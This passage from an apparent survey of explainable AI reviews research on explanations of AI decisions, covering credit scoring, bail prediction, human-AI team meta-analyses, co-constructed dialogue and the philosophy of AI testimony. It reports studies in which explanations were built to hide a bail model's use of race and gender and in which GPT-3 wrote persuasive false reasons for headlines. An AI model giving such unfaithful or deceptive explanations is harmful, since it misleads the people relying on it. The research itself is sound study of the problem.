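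These experiments are only partial evidence against Rudin's proposal. They compared a readable model with the same model hidden, and no group received an opaque model with a post-hoc explanation, the practice Rudin wants to end. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also point out that they could design the odd apartments because they could see from the formula that it overvalued bathrooms. Many participants missed this fault with the same formula in front of them. Similarly, an auditor with time to study the credit network could find the perverse pay rise, while a loan officer with forty applications to process probably wouldn't.

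### A misleading account of a bail model

When the model is opaque, whoever writes the explanation can choose what to leave out. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) studied this with a model that predicts whether a defendant on bail will flee or commit another crime. They asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant such a model should use. The students most wanted it to use earlier jail terms and missed court dates and to ignore race and gender.

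The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring earlier jail terms and missed court dates. They generated three explanations of it, each a short set of if-then rules. Each of 41 students saw either the model itself or one of the explanations and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Would deploy the model |
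|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Included | Left out | 9.1% |
| First explanation | Left out | Left out | 70% |
| Second explanation | Included | Included | 10% |
| Third explanation | Left out | Included | 88% |

All three explanations were excellent by a common technical standard, giving the same verdict as the model for at least 97% of the defendants in the test data. An explanation can do this while naming entirely different inputs, as long as those inputs are correlated with the ones the model uses. If everyone in one postcode belongs to a certain ethnic group and nobody elsewhere does, a rule about postcode gives the same result as a rule about ethnicity in every case. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an unfaithful explanation can agree with the model perfectly, even when the explanation names only an acceptable input and the model uses only a forbidden one.

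Each group had only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but such a large gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The study measured trust, and nobody made a bail decision. The students' reasoning was sensible, since they rejected the model whenever they saw that it used race and gender. The researchers had warned them that the explanations showed correlations rather than causes, but the warning made little difference, presumably because a student who sees a rule about missed court dates cannot know that it stands in for a rule about race.

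Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explanations and trust. After the bail experiment, it is hard to know whether this is encouraging for users. More trust is good for them if the model deserves it, and the correlation cannot show whether it does.

### Feeling that one understands

People tend to think they understand how a bicycle works until someone asks them to explain it. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues looked for the same illusion in people who read feature attributions.

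Participants played private lenders on a fictional website. They saw 16 loan requests at a time, each with a model's estimate of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. The model, a random forest of 100 decision trees, used seven facts about each borrower. The researchers explained its estimates with Shapley values, which they showed by shading the cells of a table. For example, having three or more dependants lowered one borrower's estimated risk by 7 percentage points from the average of 32%.

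One group consisted of 107 crowdworkers, who first saw the estimates without any explanation. The other consisted of 40 people from a university mailing list, who did the tasks under supervision on a video call. Both groups rated their own understanding from 1 to 7 at several stages.

| Stage | Crowdworkers | Supervised group |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing only the model's estimates | 4.33 | – |
| After exploring the Shapley values | 4.75 | 4.60 |
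| After writing down how the model works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
| After a test on what the model would predict | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The test had eight questions. In six, people placed a borrower's estimated risk in one of five bands, and in the other two they picked one of three borrowers. Someone who guessed would get about 1.9 right (6/5 + 2/3). The crowdworkers averaged 2.66 and the supervised group 2.85. They had learned something, but much less than they thought, since a rating of 4 meant that they understood the relative importance of the different facts.

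It is less clear that the explanations caused the illusion. The crowdworkers already rated themselves at 4.33 before they saw any, and nobody took the test without explanations, so there is no baseline for their scores. The largest fall in ratings also came after people learned that they had done badly, which would lower most people's confidence in anything. In Rozenblit and Keil's work, having to explain was enough to make people lower their ratings. Here, that happened in the supervised group but not significantly among the crowdworkers, who spent less time on the task.

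Researchers often judge explanations by asking people to rate how well they understood, but Chromik and colleagues show that these ratings can be a full point lower once people have seen a test score. A bank that surveyed its customers about its explanation letters could easily get good ratings even if the customers had learned very little from them.

The low scores were also partly due to the explanations. Shapley values do not in general show how a model's output would change with different inputs, as the theorem on feature attribution proves. Participants could get around this by entering made-up borrowers and checking the model's estimates, but the crowdworkers spent an average of only 3.8 of their allowed 10 minutes exploring.

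### Good reasons for a wrong answer

Language models can write a reason for almost any output. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues used GPT-3, an early model far weaker than current ones, to complete both "This is true because…" and "This is false because…" for the same news headlines. They selected the most relevant and least repetitive explanations.

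In the experiment, 589 Americans rated 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw an AI's verdict and could then change the rating. Some people saw only the verdict, while others also saw a reason for it. Some of the feedback was deliberately wrong.

Wrong verdicts given without a reason raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding a reason made the wrong verdicts more harmful, raising belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowering belief in true ones by a further 0.72 points.

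Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This finding is weaker because the researchers had not planned the comparison in advance and the scale may account for some of the difference. Someone who first rates a true headline at 4 can move up by only one point after an honest explanation, but can move down by three after a deceptive one. The comparison between wrong verdicts with and without reasons avoids this problem, because both kinds of verdict push people in the same direction.

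People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected against deceptive explanations. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after a deceptive explanation. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the stated reason would not have supported the verdict even if it were true, but there was no significant effect for true headlines.

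The texts in this experiment were explanations in a looser sense than Shapley values. They gave reasons why a headline was true or false but did not describe GPT-3's calculations. A reader could check those reasons against other news sources without learning anything about the system. A bank's letter on why large debts are risky could likewise be true but unrelated to the network's calculation.

### Pooling the results

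A single experiment can give an unusual result, so it helps to combine many. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in performance in standard deviations so that they could compare very different tasks. On average, people working with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone.

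The AI's explanations made no significant difference to either result. The researchers suggested that their colleagues might put less effort into explanations and more into deciding how to divide a task between people and machines.

The relative skill of the people and the AI mattered much more. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, an AI was 73% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews and people were 55% accurate. Together they were 69% accurate, which was worse than the AI alone. In an experiment of the same design with photographs of birds, an AI was 73% accurate and people were 81% accurate, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI.

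Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated their earlier work in *AutoAnalysis*, covering only generative AI and using AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. The October 2026 version includes 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People and AI together again beat people alone, by 0.53, and fell short of whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. Unlike in the earlier work, people gained more from working with an AI when it gave an explanation.

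This revises the 2024 finding, but only tentatively. The researchers call the analysis exploratory. They tested many factors separately without correcting for the number of tests, and studies with explanations may differ from the others in their tasks or participants. They report a benefit only over people working alone, and do not report that explanations helped the pair beat the better of the two working alone.

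People can improve on their unaided performance just by agreeing with a good AI more often. Suppose an AI is right in 80 cases out of 100, and explanations lead people to accept 5% more of its advice, whether right or wrong. They will get four more cases right and one more wrong, a net gain of three, without becoming any better at noticing the AI's mistakes.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a November 2026 experiment on written explanations of advice from an AI that combines several kinds of data. The experiment measured appropriate reliance, the share of cases in which people followed right advice or overrode wrong advice. Explanations raised this share by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be chance.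 The improvement must therefore have come from cases where the AI was right. The paper warns against taking this improvement as evidence that explanations help people tell good advice from bad.

More agreement with a good model is still useful, but it doesn't help a bank that employs a loan officer to catch the network's mistakes. *Show me the evidence* (2026), on AI-supported fact-checking, describes two broad approaches to reducing overreliance. The first, which includes explanations, is to help users understand the system and how reliable it is. The second is to make users consider the evidence themselves, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did by asking people for their own estimates first. Danry and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on food choices in which restricting access to the AI's recommendation reduced overreliance. The participants found this more demanding, which might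 discourage them from using such a system outside a laboratory.

### When the explanation adds something

Explanations have clearly helped in some experiments. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed two older studies that compared people's accuracy with and without explanations from an AI. In one, people tried to spot deceptive texts, and all three kinds of explanation tested reliably improved their decisions. In the other, people judged whether a text expressed a positive or negative opinion, and explanations made little difference.

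The paper explains the contrast by estimating how much people could have gained from the explanations. It calculates how well an ideal decision-maker could do knowing only what people decided on their own, and then how well it could do if it also had the explanation. For positive and negative opinions the two results were almost the same, so even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the explanations.

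This makes intuitive sense because most people can tell a positive review from a negative one without having the word "wonderful" highlighted. Far fewer know which words suggest that a review is fake, and the 55% accuracy in the hotel experiment left much room for improvement. By the same reasoning, a loan officer who has already looked at an applicant's debts will learn little from a letter that names debt as the main factor. A note that the network's training data included very few similar applicants might be much more useful.

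*Explanations are a Means to an End* recommends first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what they missed. This is a good way to improve decisions, but like Jacovi and Goldberg's highlighted punctuation, it doesn't make the model less opaque.

### Who took part

Most participants in the main experiments were crowdworkers doing short tasks. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid each person between $1 and $2.50, and Chromik and colleagues' crowdworkers took 28.5 minutes on average. This may have affected the results, because Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2026 that crowdworkers tended to benefit less from AI than other participants. Experienced loan officers might use explanations better, or they might be too busy to read them.

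The models were also much simpler than those that create the problem. The apartment model was a linear formula, the bail model was a set of rules, and the lending model used seven facts. The researchers had good reasons to use simple models. Lakkaraju and Bastani, for example, needed one that students could read, to find out what the students would think of it. But an explanation of a deep network has to leave out far more, so it can mislead in more ways. GPT-3 was the only deep network in these four studies, and its explanations were not about its own workings.

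Short experiments also give people little chance to learn from experience. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) identifies ten studies that gave participants feedback on their performance during the main task. With years of feedback, a loan officer might learn which explanations to ignore. But that feedback would cover only approved loans, because a bank never finds out whether the people it turns down would have repaid.

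Participants in these experiments played lenders, advised on bail or judged headlines, and none of them, unlike CK, had lost anything because of a model's decision. The researchers measured whether people could predict a model, whether they trusted it and whether they made better judgments with it, but not whether a rejected applicant could use an explanation to find a £400 mistake in the bank's records or win an appeal. The applicant might also need to ask about an unclear part of the explanation, which a fixed text does not allow.

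## Arguments for explanation as a social exchange

Many researchers think of explaining as something people do together, with questions and corrections. They therefore see one-way explanations, such as a letter telling an applicant why a loan was refused, as a basic fault in explainable AI.

Much of the support for this view comes from computer scientist Tim Miller's survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which collects what philosophers and psychologists have learned about everyday explanations. Miller concludes that these explanations are contrastive, since someone who asks why a thing happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of something else. They are also selective, because people pick one or two causes out of many, and social, because the choice depends on what the speaker thinks the listener already knows.

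Suppose our applicant, who earns £30,000 and owes £25,000, has a sister who earns £40,000 and owes the same. The nine-number network gives the sister 0.15 and the applicant 0.05, so the bank lends only to the sister. If the applicant means "why me and not my sister?", the answer is income, because their debts are equal. If the applicant owed £20,000 last year and means "why now, when I would have got the loan then?", the answer is debt. Feature attributions are ambiguous in the same way, because they depend on a baseline. Miller's work suggests that it is sensible to choose the baseline by finding out which comparison the applicant has in mind, which a standard letter can't do.

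An explanation has to be selective to be usable, but selection can also mislead. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment, some explanations of the bail model misled users by leaving out race and gender.

### A conversation at the bank

Imagine that the applicant can talk to a loan officer who is able to rerun the network. The applicant asks why the bank refused the loan, and the officer answers that the debt was too high for the income. This is true, but the applicant objects that their sister owes exactly as much and got her loan. The officer explains that the sister earns £10,000 more. (Let's assume the sister doesn't mind.)

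"So I need to earn £40,000?" asks the applicant. That is a misunderstanding, and the officer would not have discovered it by posting a letter. The officer tries a few figures in the network and replies that earning £33,000 would be enough, as would owing £375 less. The applicant then remembers paying off £400 last month, which the bank's six-week-old figure doesn't include. With a debt of £24,600 the score is 0.082, just above the threshold of 0.08, and the bank approves the loan.

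The applicant began by wanting a reason and ended by correcting the bank's records, which neither of them could have predicted. Researchers call this joint work co-construction, and those who favor it find three faults in earlier work on explainable AI:

- It treats an explanation as complete once it describes the system accurately, and the person who receives it as passive.
- When it does adapt to people, it usually adapts to a fixed profile, such as their expertise or their role. The applicant's profile stayed the same throughout the conversation, but their understanding changed with every answer.
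- It assumes that somebody can identify what needs explaining before the conversation starts.

*Monitoring* and *scaffolding* are supposed to repair these faults. Monitoring means checking what the other person has understood so far, and scaffolding means adjusting one's help to that understanding. The term "scaffolding" comes from research on how adults help children with tasks slightly beyond their ability and withdraw the help as the children improve. In a conversation, each person can scaffold the other. For example, the applicant's wrong guess of £40,000 helped the officer see what to clear up.

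This idea can be stated formally. At time t, the explainer has a goal G(t), which is what the other person should understand, and an estimate M(t) of what that person already understands. The explainer has to infer M(t) from questions, nods and frowns, keeps it up to date by monitoring, and tries to close the gap between M(t) and G(t) by scaffolding. When the applicant guesses £40,000 and the right answer is £33,000, the gap is £7,000. When the applicant mentions the £400, the goal changes. The formal version doesn't specify how a machine should infer M(t), or how it should measure the gap when this isn't a sum of money.

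Monitoring clearly matters in some joint tasks. The psychologists Clark and Krych had one person instruct another in building Lego models. Pairs who could not monitor each other at all, because the instructions were on tape, made eight times as many errors as pairs who could. But building a Lego model is quite different from understanding a credit score, and the case for co-construction in explanations rested at first on studies of other kinds of conversation. Machines might even have an advantage over people in drawing out questions. Howley and colleagues found that students asked more questions when they learned with a robot than with a human teacher, perhaps because they felt less pressure to show that they had understood.

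Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, illustrate what goes wrong without these activities. In one scenario, a health app tells Margaret, who is 72, to discuss something with her doctor. She asks what she said to cause concern and gets a list that includes an average blood pressure of 142/91 over 14 days and a medication adherence score of 61%. She reads it twice and doesn't mention it at her next appointment. The list is accurate, but the app cannot tell that she is confused. In another scenario, a student, Kimi, gets the same kind of algebra problem wrong three times, and an AI tutor gives her the same correct explanation each time. Her mistake is about which term to isolate first, and a human tutor would probably have tried a different explanation by then.

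### Explainable but still opaque

The loan officer in the example did not know why the network had a weight of 1.5, and never needed to. Esposito (2023), in *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, builds a general argument on this kind of observation. Esposito is a sociologist, and uses "transparency" to mean that people can understand a system's inner workings. The argument has four premises:

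1. People explain their decisions without giving anyone access to their thoughts, let alone their neurons. Esposito takes this from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that communication never moves a thought from one head to another. Listeners construct their own understanding from what the speaker offers.
2. An explanation is a new communication, which a person produces when somebody asks and fits to the question. It succeeds if the listener understands enough to respond, object or elaborate.
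3. The process that produces the explanation can therefore be separate from the process that produced the decision.
4. It would be a double standard to ask more of machines than of people.

It follows that a machine can be explainable and stay opaque. If so, engineers don't have to trade accuracy for intelligibility, though many researchers believe they do. The writer David Weinberger has warned that demanding explanations could mean making AI "artificially stupid". Esposito replies that AI systems only have to learn to communicate, not become more stupid.

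The first premise is hard to deny, but the test of success in the second is flawed because a false explanation can pass it. The letter described earlier gave a short employment history as the reason for the refusal, although the network had no input for employment history. The letter still passes the test because the applicant could understand it, object to it, send in old payslips and ask for a review, even though none of this would affect the decision.

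Esposito accepts that the information in an explanation will usually differ from the information the machine used, but this difference can be harmless or harmful. The statement that £375 less debt would have been enough also comes from a separate process, in which an employee changes a number and reruns the network, and it mentions none of the nine weights. But the employee would have arrived at a different figure if the network had behaved differently, whereas the bank could have sent the letter about employment history whatever the network did. Esposito's argument works for explanations that depend on the network's behaviour in this way, and they are enough to show that a network can be explained while it remains opaque. The argument does not support fluent text that has no connection to the system's behaviour.

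The Court of Justice seems to have made a similar distinction in CK's case, when it asked for plain language but insisted that the explanation describe what the credit agency had "actually applied".

Conversation can make the problem worse, because a good conversational partner uses what the other person has said. In a third scenario from Mathur and Desai, David tells a travel assistant that he has a child and likes the outdoors. When he asks about its recommendation, he is told that it gave priority to family-friendly parks for those reasons. David is satisfied, but he can't tell whether his remarks affected the recommendation or the assistant only used them afterwards to justify it.

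Esposito does add that a successful explanation doesn't guarantee that people will use a machine's results well. But that limit concerns what users do with an explanation, and David's problem is that he doesn't know whether his explanation is true.

### People make up reasons too

Evidence supports the premise about a double standard. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that people overestimate how transparent human decisions are, and that AI does not much worse in some respects and better in others.

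Research on "choice blindness" provides evidence about the reasons people give for their choices. Johansson and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. They then used sleight of hand to give some participants the photograph they had rejected, and asked them to justify choosing it. Most didn't notice the switch and sincerely explained a choice they had never made.

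A later experiment complicates the argument that, if loan officers are like this, it may seem unfair to complain about a network whose explanations don't match its calculations. When the researchers showed people the same faces again, those who had not noticed the switch tended to pick the face they had defended instead of the one they had originally preferred. Strandberg and colleagues found a similar effect with political opinions. They gave people false feedback about their own answers, and the resulting change of attitude was still there a week later, especially among people who had given reasons for it.

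The invented reasons were therefore fairly informative about people's future behaviour, even though they were false about the past. One explanation is that people who give a reason commit themselves to acting on it, and others criticise them if they don't. A loan officer who blames a refusal on a short employment history will face awkward questions after approving someone with a shorter one. A typical post-hoc explanation method creates no such commitment, because it analyses a network's outputs without changing the network. If the method attributes a decision to age when the network used ethnicity, it will make the same mistake tomorrow unless a person notices and fixes it.

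This is a good reply to the charge of a double standard, but it helps some applicants more than others. Suppose the officer turned somebody down because of their ethnicity, sincerely told them the reason was their employment history, and from then on applied a strict rule about employment history to everyone. The explanation would be accurate for later applicants but still false for the person already refused.

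Both people's and machines' reasons can be checked, and machines' are easier to test in one respect, since an investigator can rerun a network with one fact changed, as in the case of Eric's eyebrows. But colleagues and customers check a person's reasons in the ordinary course of work, while nobody checks a machine's account until someone with access decides to run the tests.

In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh reject equal standards for humans and algorithms and describe two kinds of situation in which algorithms should meet higher ones. Scale is an obvious reason to agree, since a biased network can affect every applicant in the country, while a biased officer affects only the applicants at one desk.

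### A points rule and a chatbot

In Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, the test of an explanation is what people can do with it. By this standard a system is explainable if it gives its users dependable ways to check it, predict it and put it right. They imagine a clinic that has to decide which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. At first the staff use a points rule:

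score = 1.0 (abnormal ECG) + 1.0 (raised troponin) + 0.5 (over 65) − 1.0 (clear cause other than the heart)

An ECG records the heart's electrical activity, and troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. Anyone with 2 points or more sees the specialist.

Priya, a nurse, enters the details of a patient over 65 who has an abnormal ECG and whose troponin result hasn't come back yet. The score is 1.5. When the result comes back raised, Priya changes that one field and the score becomes 2.5. Dana, a physician, asks why the patient is now going to the specialist, and Priya answers that it is the ECG plus the troponin. Dana can check this without a calculator. Those two findings are worth 2 points by themselves, so the patient's age made no difference to the referral.

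Later the clinic adds a chatbot. Given the same information, it recommends the specialist, citing the patient's age and ECG but treating the troponin as uncertain. Dana asks what would reverse the recommendation, and the chatbot answers that a normal troponin and a less worrying ECG might. Dana then asks what would happen if only the troponin were normal. The chatbot replies that this depends on the overall picture, but that it would still lean towards the specialist. The points rule gives a definite no, because the score would fall back to 1.5.

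The chatbot's answers all sound reasonable, but hardly anything that happened next could prove them wrong. What it told Dana would fit whether or not it recommended the specialist for the next patient with a normal troponin. Pafla and colleagues accept that a chatbot may happen to describe the effect of a change correctly, but they object that Dana has no guarantee of it.

The example is invented, so it shows how a conversation can fail to explain but not how often this happens. Dana also missed the best test, which was to re-enter the patient's details with only the troponin changed and see what the chatbot recommended. That would be more informative than asking the chatbot to predict its own behaviour, although the result might vary between attempts and would apply only to very similar patients.

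The comparison also unfairly favors the rule, which replaces the deep network, as Rudin recommends, rather than explaining it. A clear rule can still be a bad one. For example, a patient over 65 with raised troponin and a normal ECG would score 1.5 and not be referred to the specialist. But a doctor who thinks this is dangerous at least knows which number to dispute.

Pafla and colleagues limit their claim to open-ended chat. They think larger models could be explainable in their sense if designers added records or settings that users could inspect and edit. A bank's chatbot could do something like this by showing the figures it used, letting the applicant change them, and rerunning the credit network after each change.

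People can also make checkable commitments without giving a formula. In a waiting room that Pafla and colleagues describe, the screen calls tickets 7 and 9, then 31, 27 and 44. An AI assistant displays the message "Triage override applied" with a list of factors such as higher risk, but the patients keep arguing. Then Mae, the senior clerk, tells them that there has been a bus accident, that the next two calls will also be emergencies, and that ticket 10 will follow. Everyone sits down again. Mae hasn't explained how the assistant ranked anybody, but the patients can check whether ticket 10 comes after the next two calls. If the screen calls ticket 52 instead, they will know to complain to Mae.

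### Giving and asking for reasons

The philosopher Robert Brandom has built a theory of meaning on commitments like Mae's. In his theory, a speaker who asserts a claim takes responsibility for it. The speaker accepts whatever follows from the claim, rules out whatever conflicts with it, and must defend it to anyone who challenges it. Brandom calls this practice of making and defending claims "giving and asking for reasons". The "space of reasons" is the network of claims that support or exclude one another.

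Suppose a loan officer tells an applicant, "Your debt is too high for your income." The officer is now committed to the claim that less debt would have helped, and can't also maintain that the bank would have refused the loan anyway because of the applicant's postcode. The applicant may repeat the claim to a partner and, if the partner doubts it, refer the partner to the officer. Each of them keeps track of what the others have committed themselves to, which Brandom calls "scorekeeping". If the officer lends next week to someone with the same income and more debt, the applicant can challenge the officer about it.

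Making an assertion takes more than saying the right words. Brandom gives the example of a two-year-old who walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire, but doesn't grab a favourite toy and run. The child doesn't grasp what the sentence commits a person to. A parrot that squawks "That is red" at red things grasps even less and makes no claim, although we can learn from the squawk that something red is nearby, as we could from a light sensor.

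In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue that AI systems, like parrots, can't make claims, so their outputs are not testimony. Making a claim is an action for which the speaker is responsible, and nearly everyone who writes on the ethics of AI agrees that machines can't be morally responsible for what they do. Sparrow and Flenady think this is because we couldn't tell whether a machine felt remorse or had suffered a punishment, but their argument works with any other account of why machines can't be responsible.

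Sparrow and Flenady hold that a machine's output gives us a reason to believe something only if a person vouches for it. They would say this applies even to a thermometer, which seems to give me a reason to wear a coat without anyone's testimony. On their account, a manufacturer or a regulator vouched for the thermometer long ago, and we overlook this because it happened earlier in the chain.

The person who vouches for a machine does not need to know everything about how it works. It may be enough that someone with a record of good judgment has watched it for a long time and found it reliable. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it worked, and they had good grounds for doing so. This suggests that a stricter view goes too far. On that view, a doctor who gives a diagnosis owes the patient reasons, a completely opaque tool can't supply any, and so doctors should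 perhaps not count its output as evidence at all.

But a good record supports only the kind of claim that people have tested. If a bank's network has predicted defaults well for ten years, the bank can vouch for its prediction that an applicant is likely to default. The bank can vouch for a chatbot's statement that the applicant was refused because of debt only if someone has checked the chatbot's explanations against the network, case by case.

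Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, uses Brandom's theory to argue that AI systems can count as rational agents however complex their networks are. On this view, any system that can play Brandom's game of offering reasons and asking other people for theirs has a place in the space of reasons.

Marchettoni is surely right that a system's complexity doesn't stop it from giving reasons. Brains are complex too, and people accept a loan officer's reasons without understanding the officer's brain. But this doesn't answer Sparrow and Flenady, who disagree with Marchettoni about whether taking part in the exchange of reasons depends on skill or on standing. They exclude machines, even simple ones, because nobody can hold a machine responsible.

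If making an assertion is a matter of skill, we can test whether a chatbot can do it. For example, if a credit chatbot outputs that a debt of £24,625 would have been low enough, it should also output that £24,000 would have been, even in a new conversation, and it should withdraw the claim when someone shows it to be false. If making an assertion is instead a matter of standing, a chatbot could pass all these tests and still not be making one, just as someone who imitates a judge perfectly has no power to send anyone to prison. *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* takes the second position and describes the outputs of language models as simulated assertions.

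The applicant doesn't need to settle much of this philosophical debate. A chatbot with the skill would be useful whatever its standing, because its answers would be stable enough to check. But when an explanation is wrong, the applicant also needs someone with the power and the duty to correct the decision. When the credit agency in Vienna wouldn't explain CK's score, she complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain it, an order it could hardly have given to the scoring system.

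Sparrow and Flenady also worry that the wrong person will have to answer for what an AI says. If a bank tells a junior officer to read out a chatbot's explanations to customers, the officer appears to vouch for claims that they can't verify. To avoid this, *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) advises against systems that largely replace human decision-making and leave people to check the outputs. It argues that when AI is used in other roles, people can still explain their decisions, even if an opaque system has supported them. For instance, a loan officer might make each decision and write down the reasons before using the network to pick out cases that deserve a second look. The explanation would be the officer's own, but the bank would save much less time than it had hoped.

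### Reasons that fit together

Users may need more than a separate reason for each output, even if somebody takes responsibility for every reason. Queloz (2025), in *Explainability Through Systematicity*, distinguishes *mechanistic* opacity, which concerns a network's inner workings, from *rational* opacity, which concerns how an output was derived and why anyone should accept it. Developers mostly need to reduce mechanistic opacity, while users more often face rational opacity. Queloz thinks users need systematicity, meaning that a system's outputs should fit into a consistent, coherent and comprehensive body of thought that rests on few principles. An AI system that can produce a new principle to justify every decision does not help them, however good each principle sounds.

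Queloz identifies five purposes that systematicity can serve, which are easy to apply to a bank's chatbot:

| Function | What it gives people | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutive | Outputs that hang together well enough to seem like one point of view | The chatbot doesn't treat debt as harmless in one answer and decisive in the next |
| Hermeneutic | An understanding of what an output implies and what supports it | The applicant can work out what "too much debt" means for a smaller loan |
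| Epistemological | A test of whether to accept an output | The officer compares the stated reason with what the bank already knows |
| Critical | A way to find conflicts and unfairness | An auditor compares the reasons that similar applicants received |
| Didactic | Material that is easier to learn and remember | New staff learn a few lending principles instead of a thousand cases |

How much systematicity a system needs depends on which of these functions matters, and to whom. An auditor who is looking for discrimination needs principles that the bank applies in the same way to everyone. Someone who wants help with a limerick needs almost none. (As Queloz remarks, philosophers learn at cocktail parties that one can systematise to the point of being a bore.)

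This improves on Esposito's test because each explanation can be checked against the others. Suppose the bank tells its customers that a higher income always counts in their favour. An auditor who compared that claim with enough individual results could find the borrower whose score falls after a pay rise.

The auditor would need the results as well as the reasons, though, because a set of explanations can be systematic and still be unfaithful. In the bail experiment, the explanation students trusted most was a short, consistent list of rules that hid the model's use of race and gender.

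## Studies of explanation through dialogue

If people build explanations together, transcripts of their conversations should show how they do it. In *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) collected 398 explanation dialogues and labelled their parts by hand as questions, explanations, acknowledgements or arguments. The dialogues came from journalists' interviews, Supreme Court hearings, question sessions on Reddit, and logs of people talking to chatbots.

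They drew simple rules from this material. A dialogue usually opens with a question, and the explainer either answers it or asks for clarification. The questioner can then accept the answer, ask for more, or dispute it. A dispute starts an argument within the explanation, and the two can return to explaining when the argument ends. The bank applicant's objection that a sister with the same debt got her loan was such a dispute.

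Arguments were common in conversations between people, except in the Reddit sessions, and rare in conversations with chatbots, perhaps because the chatbots of the time were not worth arguing with. An earlier theoretical model by Douglas Walton also included a stage for examining whether the explanation had worked, but Madumal and colleagues found no separate stage like that in their transcripts. The closest equivalent was the listener's acknowledgement, which is unreliable because people often say they understand when they don't.

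To test the rules, the researchers had 14 people play Ticket to Ride, a game about building railway routes, with help from a software agent. The agent tracked where the opponent was looking and predicted the opponent's next routes, and a hidden researcher put its predictions into sentences. In one exchange, the agent predicted a line from Pittsburgh to Houston. The player objected that the opponent was going to El Paso, and the agent agreed, because the opponent's gaze had moved there. Of 101 such dialogues, 96 followed the rules. This figure overstates the support for the rules, because the hidden researcher was following them too, so half of every conversation fitted by design. The test also checked only the order of the moves, and a conversation can follow every rule without the player understanding any more than before.

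### Listeners rarely say they are lost

Wachsmuth and Alshomary (2022), in *Mama Always Had a Way of Explaining Things So I Could Understand*, looked more closely at how explainers check on their listeners. They used a video series by the magazine *Wired* in which an expert explains a topic such as black holes to a child, a teenager, an undergraduate, a graduate student and finally a colleague. They divided 65 of these conversations into 1,550 turns, and five freelancers labelled each turn by its function. The table leaves out the less common labels.

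| What the turn did | Explainers' turns | Listeners' turns |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an explanation | 51.8% | 35.5% |
| Tested what the other person already knew | 14.1% | 0.1% |
| Tested whether the other person had understood | 7.1% | 0% |
| Asked for an explanation | 5.9% | 12.5% |
| Gave feedback | 7.7% | 29.5% |
| Signalled understanding | 4.7% | 13.7% |
| Signalled a failure to understand | 0.1% | 2.1% |

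The experts spent about a fifth of their turns testing the listener, a form of monitoring. They had good reason to, because listeners signalled that they had not understood in only 16 of their 760 turns. An explainer who waits for the other person to admit confusion will usually miss it, as the health app did with Margaret. Some of these listeners may have understood everything, but Wachsmuth and Alshomary did not test their understanding.

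The experts also adjusted to their audience. Related topics took up 8.4% of turns in conversations with children and 30.9% in conversations with colleagues. Check questions became rarer as the listener's expertise grew. Requests for an explanation were about equally common at every level, so the number of questions someone asks is a poor guide to how much they know.

A machine would have to pick up these signals from text. Wachsmuth and Alshomary trained BERT, an early language model, to label the turns. It scored at best 0.84 out of 1 for recognising explanations, but only 0.34 for recognising that a listener had not understood. It had few examples to learn from, and the freelancers often disagreed about the labels. The conversations were also somewhat artificial, since everyone was on camera and *Wired* seems to have edited the videos.

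Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, used Llama 3.1 as the explainer, a language model with 70 billion weights, well behind current ones. They analysed its chats with 277 people, who each had up to 15 minutes to learn about the board game Quarto, black holes or the human sleep cycle. For some people, the researchers instructed the model only to act as an explainer. For the others, they also defined monitoring and scaffolding in the instructions and told the model to use both.

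The longer instructions led the model to test people's prior knowledge more often and ask more questions to check their understanding. People sent it 9.3 messages on average instead of 8.2, and stayed about a minute longer. But its replies still averaged 12 sentences of about 18 words each, or over 200 words, while the experts in the *Wired* videos averaged 44 words a turn. Speech and text are different, but Fichtel and colleagues also noticed that the model tended towards monologue under both sets of instructions. They conclude that the model could improve people's understanding in some cases, but was inconsistent in monitoring that understanding and adapting to it.

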